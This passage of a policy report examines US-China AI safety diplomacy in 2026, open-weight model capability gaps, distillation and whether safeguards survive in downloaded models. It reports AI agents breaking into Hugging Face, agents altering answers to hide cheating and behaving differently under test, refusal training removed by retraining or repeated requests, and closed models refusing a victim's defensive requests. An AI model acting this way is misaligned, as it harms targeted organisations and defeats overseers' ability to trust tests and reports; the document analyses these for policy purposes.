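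The US government could also change the incentives without an agreement with China, because Anthropic's closest competitors are other American companies and it could regulate all of them. Amodei's own plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common standards and limits. Coordination with China comes last, though he says the steps need not happen strictly in order.

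### What the Security Council heard

Amodei and Altman took their case to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met at the White House. According to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), France called the meeting, which was the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The other speakers included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face.

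Amodei wanted governments to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They would then develop ways to assess what frontier models can do and to check one another's commitments. Finally, they would adopt common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and set up a system for notifying one another of serious AI incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of these proposals.

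A ban on AI-made biological weapons would be easy to agree on because the Biological Weapons Convention, which both the United States and China have joined, already forbids countries to develop such weapons by any means. A new ban could still be useful if it required governments to make their developers test for this danger. Bengio wanted a much broader prohibition. He said no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm, and governments should license frontier AI as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.

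Altman asked for common standards for measuring models' abilities and assessing their risks. Bengio went further in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, where he called for developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as safe to release. The training requirement matters for loss of control because a model can cause harm inside the company before anyone decides whether to release it.

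Bengio, Altman and Delangue agreed most closely on reporting incidents. Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident and a shared way to report one. Altman wanted fast, accurate reporting and secure channels between governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure. Delangue wanted a rule requiring companies to share the full record of what an agent did, which would have helped Hugging Face in July.

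The two governments started with the last item on Amodei's list, the incident channel they agreed on that week. They have not announced a ban on any use of AI or a way for each to check that the other is keeping its commitments.

Amodei also repeated his call for slower development, but none of his three proposals would limit its speed. That makes them much easier for governments to accept than his essay, though they do less about the race. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that competing countries had come together over powerful technologies before and must do so again. He was appealing for cooperation in general and did not propose a speed limit for the two countries.

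### What American and Chinese experts said earlier

Experts in both countries were worried about loss of control well before 2026. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by scientists, officials and policy advisers. In China, computer scientists at Peking University had written that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. A Chinese standards committee had told companies to be careful with models that could deceive people or copy or modify themselves. In the United States, Amodei had warned the Senate about highly autonomous systems, and four senators had proposed a framework for extreme risks.

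Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged such risks, so their collection cannot be used to judge how common the worry was in either country. They also found differences. Chinese texts listed political content among the dangers of AI, and China was not part of the network of AI safety institutes that the United States and Britain were setting up.

Scientists from both countries had also issued joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings. In 2023 they called for "red lines" that no AI system may cross, and for the immediate shutdown of any that did. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, during training and before release, that their systems would not cross these lines. The scientists also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In 2024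 they warned that misuse and loss of control could threaten human existence, and compared the cooperation they wanted to Cold War efforts to prevent nuclear war.

The signatories included Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They are eminent, but they attended because they already took the danger seriously. Bengio also took part in both the 2024 statement and the Security Council meeting, so the two are not independent evidence of wide support.

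The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 carries more weight because governments signed it, including those of the United States and China. It names both deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control as possible sources of substantial risk. American and Chinese officials could therefore put loss of control on their agenda by citing language both governments have already accepted.

### Objections to a wider agenda

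The two governments have no agreed way to check a limit on training. Bengio told AFP in mid-September that the world needed guardrails like those on nuclear weapons, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). But inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can work out what thousands of chips in a data centre are doing. A developer that finds a better training method can also make a stronger model with the same chips. Amodei's outside evaluators would help check American companies, but neither government is likely to let the other choose evaluators for its own laboratories.

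Trump's opposition is a more immediate obstacle. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" in AI and that the United States was far ahead of China. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development". Russia's representative said each country should decide on its own controls (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*).

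Amodei (2026) replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and wants legal speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development completely. This answers Kratsios only in part, because a speed limit would still constrain American companies, and Trump objects to that too.

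American opinion could make Trump's position harder to hold. In an October poll that josefely cites, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. But people who want slower development don't necessarily want an agreement with China about it.

A wide agenda could also prevent agreement on a narrower one. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. Amodei's proposal illustrates the problem because it would keep the chip controls in place. If both countries slowed down on those terms, the United States would probably keep its lead, and Chinese officials could reasonably see the agreement as another way to hold China back. A dispute over the pace of development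 could then delay the incident channel if the same officials were negotiating both.

Supporters can reply that officials could discuss the two subjects in separate groups, that the September text is already wider than Bessent's original aim, and that an attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit his description of the incident channel's purpose. Adding loss of control to the agenda would therefore be a small change, whereas adding a limit on the speed of development would be a very large one. Supporters weaken their case when they present the two as a package.

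### Would talks on misuse build the tools for wider limits?

Amodei's order suggests another reply, that a narrow agreement on misuse would give officials the methods and contacts they need for a broader one. This is most plausible for incident reporting. Officials who had used a channel to warn each other about criminals would know whom to call when a company lost control of a model. But they might be less willing to report a loss of control than a crime by outsiders, because it could embarrass one of their country's leading companies.

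Some tests would be useful for both misuse and loss of control. A model's skill at hacking matters whether a criminal directs it or the model acts against instructions. But tests for misuse mostly measure what a model can do on request, while tests for loss of control must also show what it does unasked. Those results are harder to trust, because a model may behave differently during a test. Bengio told the Council that the agents in that summer's incidents had changed their answers to hide their cheating. Testing just before release would also come too late for an accident like OpenAI's, which happened during an internal test.

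Cooperation on misuse may not prepare the two governments to check limits on development. Each country gains from keeping its models away from terrorists even if the other does a poor job, so an agreement on misuse can work without much inspection. A limit on the pace of development would need more, because a country that secretly ignored it could take the lead. Years of successful cooperation against criminals might never require either government to open a data centre to inspectors. If the two governments want the option of limiting development later, their specialists would need to work on inspection separately, and could start before either government had agreed to any limit.

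## What the Chinese government and its advisers ask for

The Chinese government has not published a list of what it wants from its AI talks with the United States. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, regretted this three weeks before the September summit. Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the government's silence about its goals had let the United States shape much of the agenda.

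The Chinese government's general position on AI is much clearer, because Chinese leaders and diplomats repeat it in nearly the same words. Xi gave the fullest recent version in a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026.

### The official position

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked other countries to develop AI openly, keep it under human control, respect the differences between civilisations and recognise the UN's role in governing it. On safety, he wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to prevent "abuses and malicious use". He also spoke of preventing loss of control.

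Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, believes this was the first time Xi had publicly mentioned loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Arcesati cautions that Chinese officials use "controllable" in several senses, including political control and a preference for domestic technology. American officials therefore can't assume that their Chinese counterparts mean the same thing by "human control" as Bengio would.

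Xi used the phrase again in Shenzhen in November. According to Xinhua, he told Trump that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and ensure that humans always control the technology. Xinhua's account doesn't mention weapons or military decisions, so it doesn't confirm Bessent's claim that the leaders agreed to involve humans in all of those.

Xi wants safety measures to accompany fast development. In a July speech, he compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability. Nothing in the speech supports slowing development, so people who want to limit its pace would have to persuade Xi as well as Trump.

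The Chinese government also wants the UN to be the main place where countries agree on rules for AI. On 28 September a reporter asked whether the new dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The UN probably suits China because developing countries hold most of the seats in the General Assembly, and many of them are on good terms with China.

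Chinese officials use a similar argument against groups led by the United States. On 16 November a reporter asked about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI belongs to all of humanity, and that countries should not divide along ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles.

In July, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching" the idea of national security in AI, but he did not mention chips. Ng and Chan (2026) noted in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that China had raised this objection before. Chinese diplomats were more direct about US export controls in Geneva in 2024 and again in November 2026. Granting Xi's request on national security would require the United States to give up a large part of its China policy, while it could accept most of his other requests without changing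 its policies.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July, the day before Xi's speech, representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai to sign an agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founders include China, Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

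WAICO is based in Shanghai and is independent of the UN, though it promises to follow the UN Charter. It aims to promote international cooperation on AI and steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry's summary mentions no power to test models or punish members. WAICO also aims to widen access to AI technology and services, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states.

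Xi presented WAICO as a response to the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. He also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended and said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

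Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, sees WAICO as an attempt to compete with the United States over global rules and to get poorer countries to use Chinese AI. Schaefer writes in DigiChina that the offer is more attractive than most of China's earlier ones, but that the country's previous organisations for governing technology have not done especially well.

WAICO matters to the US-China talks because its members want wider access to AI, while Bessent wants to keep the best models away from dangerous people. Both goals can be met, since a weather service, for example, doesn't need a model that can hack banks. But if the United States asked China to publish fewer of its strongest models, the Chinese government would have to explain its answer to more than thirty governments that joined WAICO hoping for wider access.

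### What Chinese scholars propose

Chinese scholars have been more specific than officials about what the two governments should discuss. They don't speak for the government, as AI Safety in China points out, but they help shape the debate in Beijing.

In May, Xiao Qian's *Beyond the AI Race* proposed starting with narrow areas "where interests overlap and risks are clearly shared" rather than a sweeping agreement. The two sides could compare ways to test models, agree on terms, rehearse what they would do if an AI system failed, and find a way to communicate when nobody knows who caused an incident. Her main worry is that one government will mistake a malfunction in the other's system for an attack.

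By September she had put misuse by non-state actors first, as perhaps the most promising area for early cooperation. She suggested that the two governments list the kinds of infrastructure that AI-enabled cyberattacks should never hit, and work together against terrorists, fraud and deepfakes. The list would restrain governments too. If it included hospitals, for example, they would be off limits to state hackers as well as to gangs.

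Her proposals closely resemble the American case for narrow talks. One likely reason is that her centre has held 14 rounds of Track 2 talks on AI with Brookings since 2019 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). The similarity suggests that specialists from the two countries can agree, but it is weak evidence of what the Chinese government will accept.

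In January 2024, before the Geneva meeting, two other Tsinghua researchers, Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng, suggested that China and the US work together against criminals and terrorists. They expected more agreement on "non-traditional security", which includes crime and terrorism, than on military matters. Their article, which the Washington think tank CSIS translated as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, called for joint action to stop irresponsible uses of technology from disrupting "political stability and public safety".

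Wang and Zhu proposed something close to Bessent's aim more than two years before he announced it, but they wrote about fighting crime, which police can do without deciding who may have a model. In the same list of topics, they also asked the two countries not to misuse export controls, so even this early version of the idea came with a request about chips.

Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's, proposes building on Biden and Xi's Lima statement on nuclear weapons. In the June report, Sun suggests that China and the United States first persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, and then take it to the UN. They could also extend it to other weapons important for deterrence, though Sun would leave the definition to Track 2 talks at first.

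Sun also wants the two sides to make the principle more detailed. Specialists would divide the use of nuclear weapons into steps, from deployment to the final decision, and work out what AI could do wrong at each one. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the governments would need to agree on which uses to rule out. This would fill a gap in the Lima statement, which does not cover warning systems. It would not address criminals, whom Sun treats as a separate, non-military topic.

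Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai is more concerned with the terms on which China would take part. In an article for China Daily on 14 May, Cai (2026), in *Shared safety responsibility*, set out three principles:

- Reciprocity: both sides exchange test methods and incident reports, and neither writes the standards for the other to follow.
- Boundaries: the talks cover serious dangers such as cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud and loss of control, and neither side uses safety as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.
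- Openness: other countries take part in governing AI, especially those of the Global South.

Cai says explicitly that China would not treat another country's test results as an international standard, or let safety checks become "intrusive audits" of model weights and training data. These limits would allow the exchange of test methods that Bessent expects, but would rule out most ways of checking whether a Chinese company had run the tests.

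The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, took a broader view in an essay the day before. According to AI Safety in China, the essay cites Anthropic's Mythos as an example of how fast AI's abilities are growing. The essay warns that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and argues that only China and the United States can lead the world towards a solution. That argument is in some tension with the government's position that the UN should come first.

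Three weeks later, in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026), Li Yan, a senior official at CICIR, described Anthropic's decision to share Mythos only with selected partners as the creation of an "exclusive AI club" that shuts out most countries. Li concluded that China needed to develop such technology for itself. The first essay suggests that fear of Mythos may bring China to the talks, as American officials might expect, but Li's article suggests it could also persuade Chinese leaders to build an equally capable model as soon as possible.

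### Talking under pressure

Chinese writers often argue that the United States cannot expect China to cooperate on safety while restricting Chinese technology. Sun Chenghao and Zhang Xueyu of Peking University made this argument six months after the Geneva talks in *AI: What Should Be Discussed?* (Sun and Zhang, 2024). They wrote that American officials hoped to keep the AI dialogue separate from their wider technology policy, but that "engaging in dialogue while simultaneously engaging in suppression" was unlikely to create trust. They also expected complaints about sanctions to take up time meant for discussing shared risks.

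Xiao says researchers will not disagree openly or compare methods if they fear that taking part could bring political trouble or make it harder to travel. A Chinese company might also hesitate to report a dangerous test result if it expected American officials to use the result as grounds for sanctions. Xiao therefore asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks. The United States imposed such measures before the Shenzhen summit.

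*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, argues that progress on chips is the easiest way for China and the United States to check each other's sincerity. By that standard, the American decision to keep chips out of the September talks counted against the United States.

The American answer is that rivals can manage a common danger without trusting each other, and already have. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* notes that the Lima statement took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk, and agreeing meant differing visibly with Russia, which had opposed similar wording elsewhere. China still agreed to the statement while the chip controls were in force.

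Some Americans also think China uses the complaint as a bargaining tactic. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* quotes people familiar with the Geneva talks as saying that the Chinese delegation refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its chip controls. American diplomats point out that China broke off climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. The account of Geneva is anonymous, comes from one side, and is hard to reconcile with the two readouts, which describe a discussion of AI's risks. But the climate talks are a fair example of China ending useful cooperation over something unrelated.

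The events of 2024 and 2026 showed that the two governments can reach agreements under pressure, contrary to the strongest version of the Chinese argument. Sun and Zhang's argument was about trust, and those events don't disprove it. Two presidents can agree on a sentence about nuclear weapons without trusting each other, but a laboratory that describes its failed safety tests to foreign officials has to trust them not to use the information against it. The dialogue has not yet produced any such exchange, so nobody knows how much the chip controls would hinder one.

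### Why China might doubt the aim of stopping non-state actors

No Chinese official has publicly explained why China's statements on the dialogue leave out Bessent's aim. Chinese scholars have voiced two fears that could explain the omission.

One concern is that the United States would use the aim of keeping capable models from non-state actors to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Many Chinese companies publish their best models and the leading American companies do not, so a rule against letting criminals obtain a powerful model would hurt Chinese companies more. Xi has also publicly committed China to open source, and supporters of that policy can point out that open models help defenders too. According to Xiao, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

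American policy in the summer of 2026 gave Chinese officials some reason for suspicion. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. American officials and companies accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to give it some of the same abilities. Bessent himself then raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

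Cai told an interviewer in August that the United States could push Chinese models out of its market without announcing a ban. It could blacklist the developers, stop American companies from hosting their models or issue security warnings, according to Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). A joint statement that powerful open models help terrorists would make each of these steps easier to justify. The term "non-state actor" could add to the worry because, read literally, it also covers private companies such as Moonshot.

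The other fear is that China would end up following rules written in Washington. The Fudan researchers took Bessent's remark in May about putting "U.S. values" into AI models as a sign that the United States wants to set global norms. Cai wrote that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, predicted in July that the United States would use the talks to lock other countries into a permanent disadvantage.

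Not all Chinese writers see the aim of keeping capable models from non-state actors as a trap. The Fudan researchers described it as a "mutually acceptable narrative of shared threat" because it turns attention away from the two countries' own armed forces. Xiao would begin with it, according to her September article. These views suggest that the Chinese government could find support at home for accepting the aim, particularly if the text also ruled out using it against open-source models or civilian companies.

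### Where Chinese and American interests meet

The Chinese government has already raised the use of AI by terrorists and criminals, though not in its statements on the dialogue. According to Xiao, the chair's statement at the Shanghai conference in July called for closer cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorist organisations, extremist groups and transnational criminal networks. The statement commits to acting against these groups' use of AI, while Bessent wants to stop them from getting the models at all, which would require more of the companies that build them.

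Fraud is probably the easiest subject to start with. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that cooperation against telephone and online fraud had produced good results and could go further, according to Xinhua. Cai and Xiao both list AI-enabled fraud among the subjects for the dialogue. Police in the two countries could share information about how gangs use cloned voices or fake videos without revealing anything about how to build a frontier model. This would help both governments learn which models the gangs use and how they got them, though it would not stop gangs from getting models.

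The two countries also have similar reasons to fear attacks on banks, power grids and hospitals. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance writes that both have a national security interest in preventing terrorists and criminals from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Cooperating against attacks on infrastructure is harder than cooperating against fraud, because each government suspects the other of hacking the same kinds of targets and would be reluctant to describe its own weak points.

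The two governments' interests in domestic stability overlap only in part. Neither wants a false video to cause a bank run or a riot, and Xiao has proposed that they respond jointly to deepfakes and make their systems for labelling AI-generated content compatible. But the Chinese government also treats forbidden political speech as a threat to stability, and its AI safety rules cover such content. If Chinese officials asked for help tracing the people behind an AI-made video, American officials would need to know whether it was used to defraud people or to criticise the Communist Party.

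## Whether access can be limited while strong models are published openly

Even if the United States and China required every AI company to vet its customers and guard its servers, a criminal could still download a model whose developer had published the weights. Governments could not recover the copies through any later agreement. How much this matters depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, which run only on servers their developers control.

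The most popular open-weight models are now Chinese. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among hundreds of AI systems, all came from Chinese companies and had open weights, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

### How far open models trail closed ones

Evaluators usually express the gap in months. They test an open model, find an earlier closed model that did about as well, and count the time between the two releases. CAISI, the US government's testing body, did this for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and again in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The research institute Epoch AI tracks the overall gap and gives a newer figure for hacking in *Open-weight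 models*.

| Evaluator, 2026 | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May | Best models since January | Overall | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

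DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind, but DeepSeek chose which tests to report. CAISI's estimate is more believable because CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that were not public.

The figures show no steady trend. UK AISI measured a hacking gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has since narrowed on its tests. But Epoch AI measured an overall lag of three months in October 2025 and a slightly longer one in May 2026.

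In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat one of Anthropic's recent flagship models in a popular ranking, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. Government testers found a much larger gap in hacking, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious result, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

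The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target, though a small business with old software might not be.

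### Turning the gap into months

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. In late April 2026, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6, and the best closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4. The gap of about 8 points matched Epoch's average for the year to that point.

To turn points into time, one needs to know how fast the best models improve. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so the top score rose 5.9 points in a little over five months, or about 14 points a year. The estimate is then:

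8 points ÷ 14 points a year ≈ 0.57 years, or about 7 months

Epoch's figure for the same gap is four months. The division assumes smooth progress, but the top score rises in jumps as companies release new models, so a closed model may reach a given score later than a smooth line would suggest. For example, Gemini 3 Pro passed Kimi K2.6's score only five months before K2.6 came out.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's margin of error for K2.6's score runs from about 148 to 159, so the true gap could be much smaller or somewhat larger than 8 points. Four to seven months is a reasonable range for the lag, but only a rough guide to the future. If closed models began to improve by 20 points a year and open models stayed 8 points behind, the lag would shrink to about five months.

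### What defenders could do with the time

UK AISI calls the lag preparation time, when defenders can repair flaws before anyone can download an equally capable model. Anthropic's staged release of Mythos depended on this lag. If the lag in hacking ability is six or seven months, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, would have been due around October or November. But Mythos was an unusually large advance, and UK AISI cautions that its own results do not predict whether open models will match Mythos.

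A few months is enough for a large bank to find and fix flaws in its most important software. That time is less useful to a hospital that depends on old machines and can't easily shut them down for repairs. Software makers also have to get each fix to their users quickly. An October report by Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped. In such cases, defenders have only the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.

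Open models are also cheap to run. UK AISI paid about $85 to run a long simulated attack with either of two Claude models, but estimated the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro didn't get as far as the others, but a criminal could afford to run it many times.

A few months would make much less difference in biology. Defences such as new vaccines or better screening of synthetic DNA orders take years to build, and people cannot be protected as quickly as software can be updated.

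If the gap closed completely, staged access to American models would gain defenders no time, because anyone could download an equally good model on the day the vetted partners got theirs. If the gap widened to 21 points at the same rate of progress, defenders would have about 18 months, long enough to patch old systems and replace some of them. A longer lag would only postpone the problem, unless developers stopped publishing the weights of models above some level of danger.

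### Distillation and the dispute over it

American officials and companies say that one reason the gap is small is that Chinese developers copy American models through distillation. The developer doing the copying never needs the other model's weights. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer prepares a large number of prompts in the area it wants to improve, such as programming.
2. It sends them to a stronger model and saves the answers, often with the reasoning the model gives.
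3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own model to produce similar answers.

Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access in China, so a Chinese developer would usually have to hide its identity to query their models.

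In February 2026 Anthropic published the most detailed accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The accusation relies on account records that only Anthropic can see, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. Outsiders also can't tell from it how much the Chinese models gained.

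The evidence about Z.ai is weaker. Researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of two American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Outsiders can look for similarities between two models' answers, but a model may pick up another's habits unintentionally if its developer trains it on text from the internet, which is full of AI writing.

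The Chinese government replied by accusing the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", ABC News reported in September. This does not address the accusation about the accounts, though it might be a fair complaint about American policy.

Distillation probably shortens the preparation time, though nobody outside the companies can measure by how much. For keeping capable models from criminals, this matters more than whether distillation is theft. American companies can slow distillation by checking their customers more carefully and watching for thousands of accounts that send similar requests. Limiting a model like Mythos to vetted partners also helps, because a developer can't collect answers from a model it can't use. But Chinese researchers have made advances of their own, so stopping all distillation would not stop Chinese developers from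 publishing capable models.

### Why safeguards in downloaded models don't last

A downloaded model, like a stolen one, runs without the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers. Its training to refuse harmful requests is part of the weights, so it is included in the download, but users can undo it by retraining the model, and UK AISI says this is often easy.

Some users would not need to go to that trouble. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but did not refuse any of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and UK AISI then just repeated the request.

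Researchers are trying to make the protections harder to remove, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that there is less harmful knowledge to restore. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and UK AISI, tried this with material related to biological weapons. Their models resisted long attempts to retrain them on the missing subject and were no worse at other things. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, and they were small by current standards.

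Filtering is less promising for hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack software is largely the knowledge needed to write and repair it. A developer who wants to sell a good programming model can't easily leave hacking out of it. Z.ai says in *GLM-5.3*, its own description of the model, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company extended its later training.

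### The argument for openness

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave the Security Council the best-known example of open models helping defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into his company in July, his team first asked closed American models for help. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used an open Chinese model instead, according to Roytburg. Delangue told the Council that he worried less about powerful AI than about a few companies and countries controlling it.

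His story shows a fault in the closed models, since a filter that can't distinguish defence from attack may refuse to help the victim. American companies can reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance, as Anthropic does. But a company that applies only once it is under attack can't wait for approval, and an American company might turn down an applicant from a country it distrusts.

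Openness has other advantages. UK AISI notes that users can run an open model without sending private data to its developer, and that the developer can't alter or withdraw a model they depend on. Some safety research also requires the weights. Poorer countries have a further reason to want open models, since they could lose access if a few foreign companies controlled every good model. Pakistan's representative warned the Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

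The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts Delangue's view with that of Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI. Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. He says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", which would still allow companies to publish most models.

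The Hugging Face case is compatible with that position. The model that helped, GLM-5.2, was good enough even though it trailed the best closed models at hacking by at least four months. A rule that held back only more dangerous models would still have let Hugging Face use GLM-5.2. But the case would count against a rule strict enough to hold it back too, and defenders may need stronger models as attackers' models improve.

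Companies on both sides of the argument have a commercial interest in it. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open models, while OpenAI sells access to closed ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available.

### Signs of restriction in 2026

Some Chinese companies had begun to close their best models for reasons unrelated to safety. In the spring, Alibaba was looking for ways to cover its costs, and keeping its most advanced models closed let it charge for them, according to Thorbecke (2026). ByteDance had never published its models.

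The first clear delay because of danger came in August, when Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks over its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners tested the model during the delay, and Z.ai then published it for anyone to use. Two weeks is long enough to discover a serious problem, but most organisations need far longer to repair their systems.

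The Chinese government was also reconsidering open publication. In May a group of legal scholars recommended three levels of control, according to Quartz (2026). Developers would only have to register routine open-source software, the authorities would vet more sensitive tools, and the most powerful systems would be kept inside China or not released publicly. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials discussed limits on foreign access to such models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July. Yet heads of Chinese laboratories said that summer they had felt no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, a day early.

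On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would cover deploying some models abroad but not access through an online service, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes a post in which a state-linked account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had, by 22 October, completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas.

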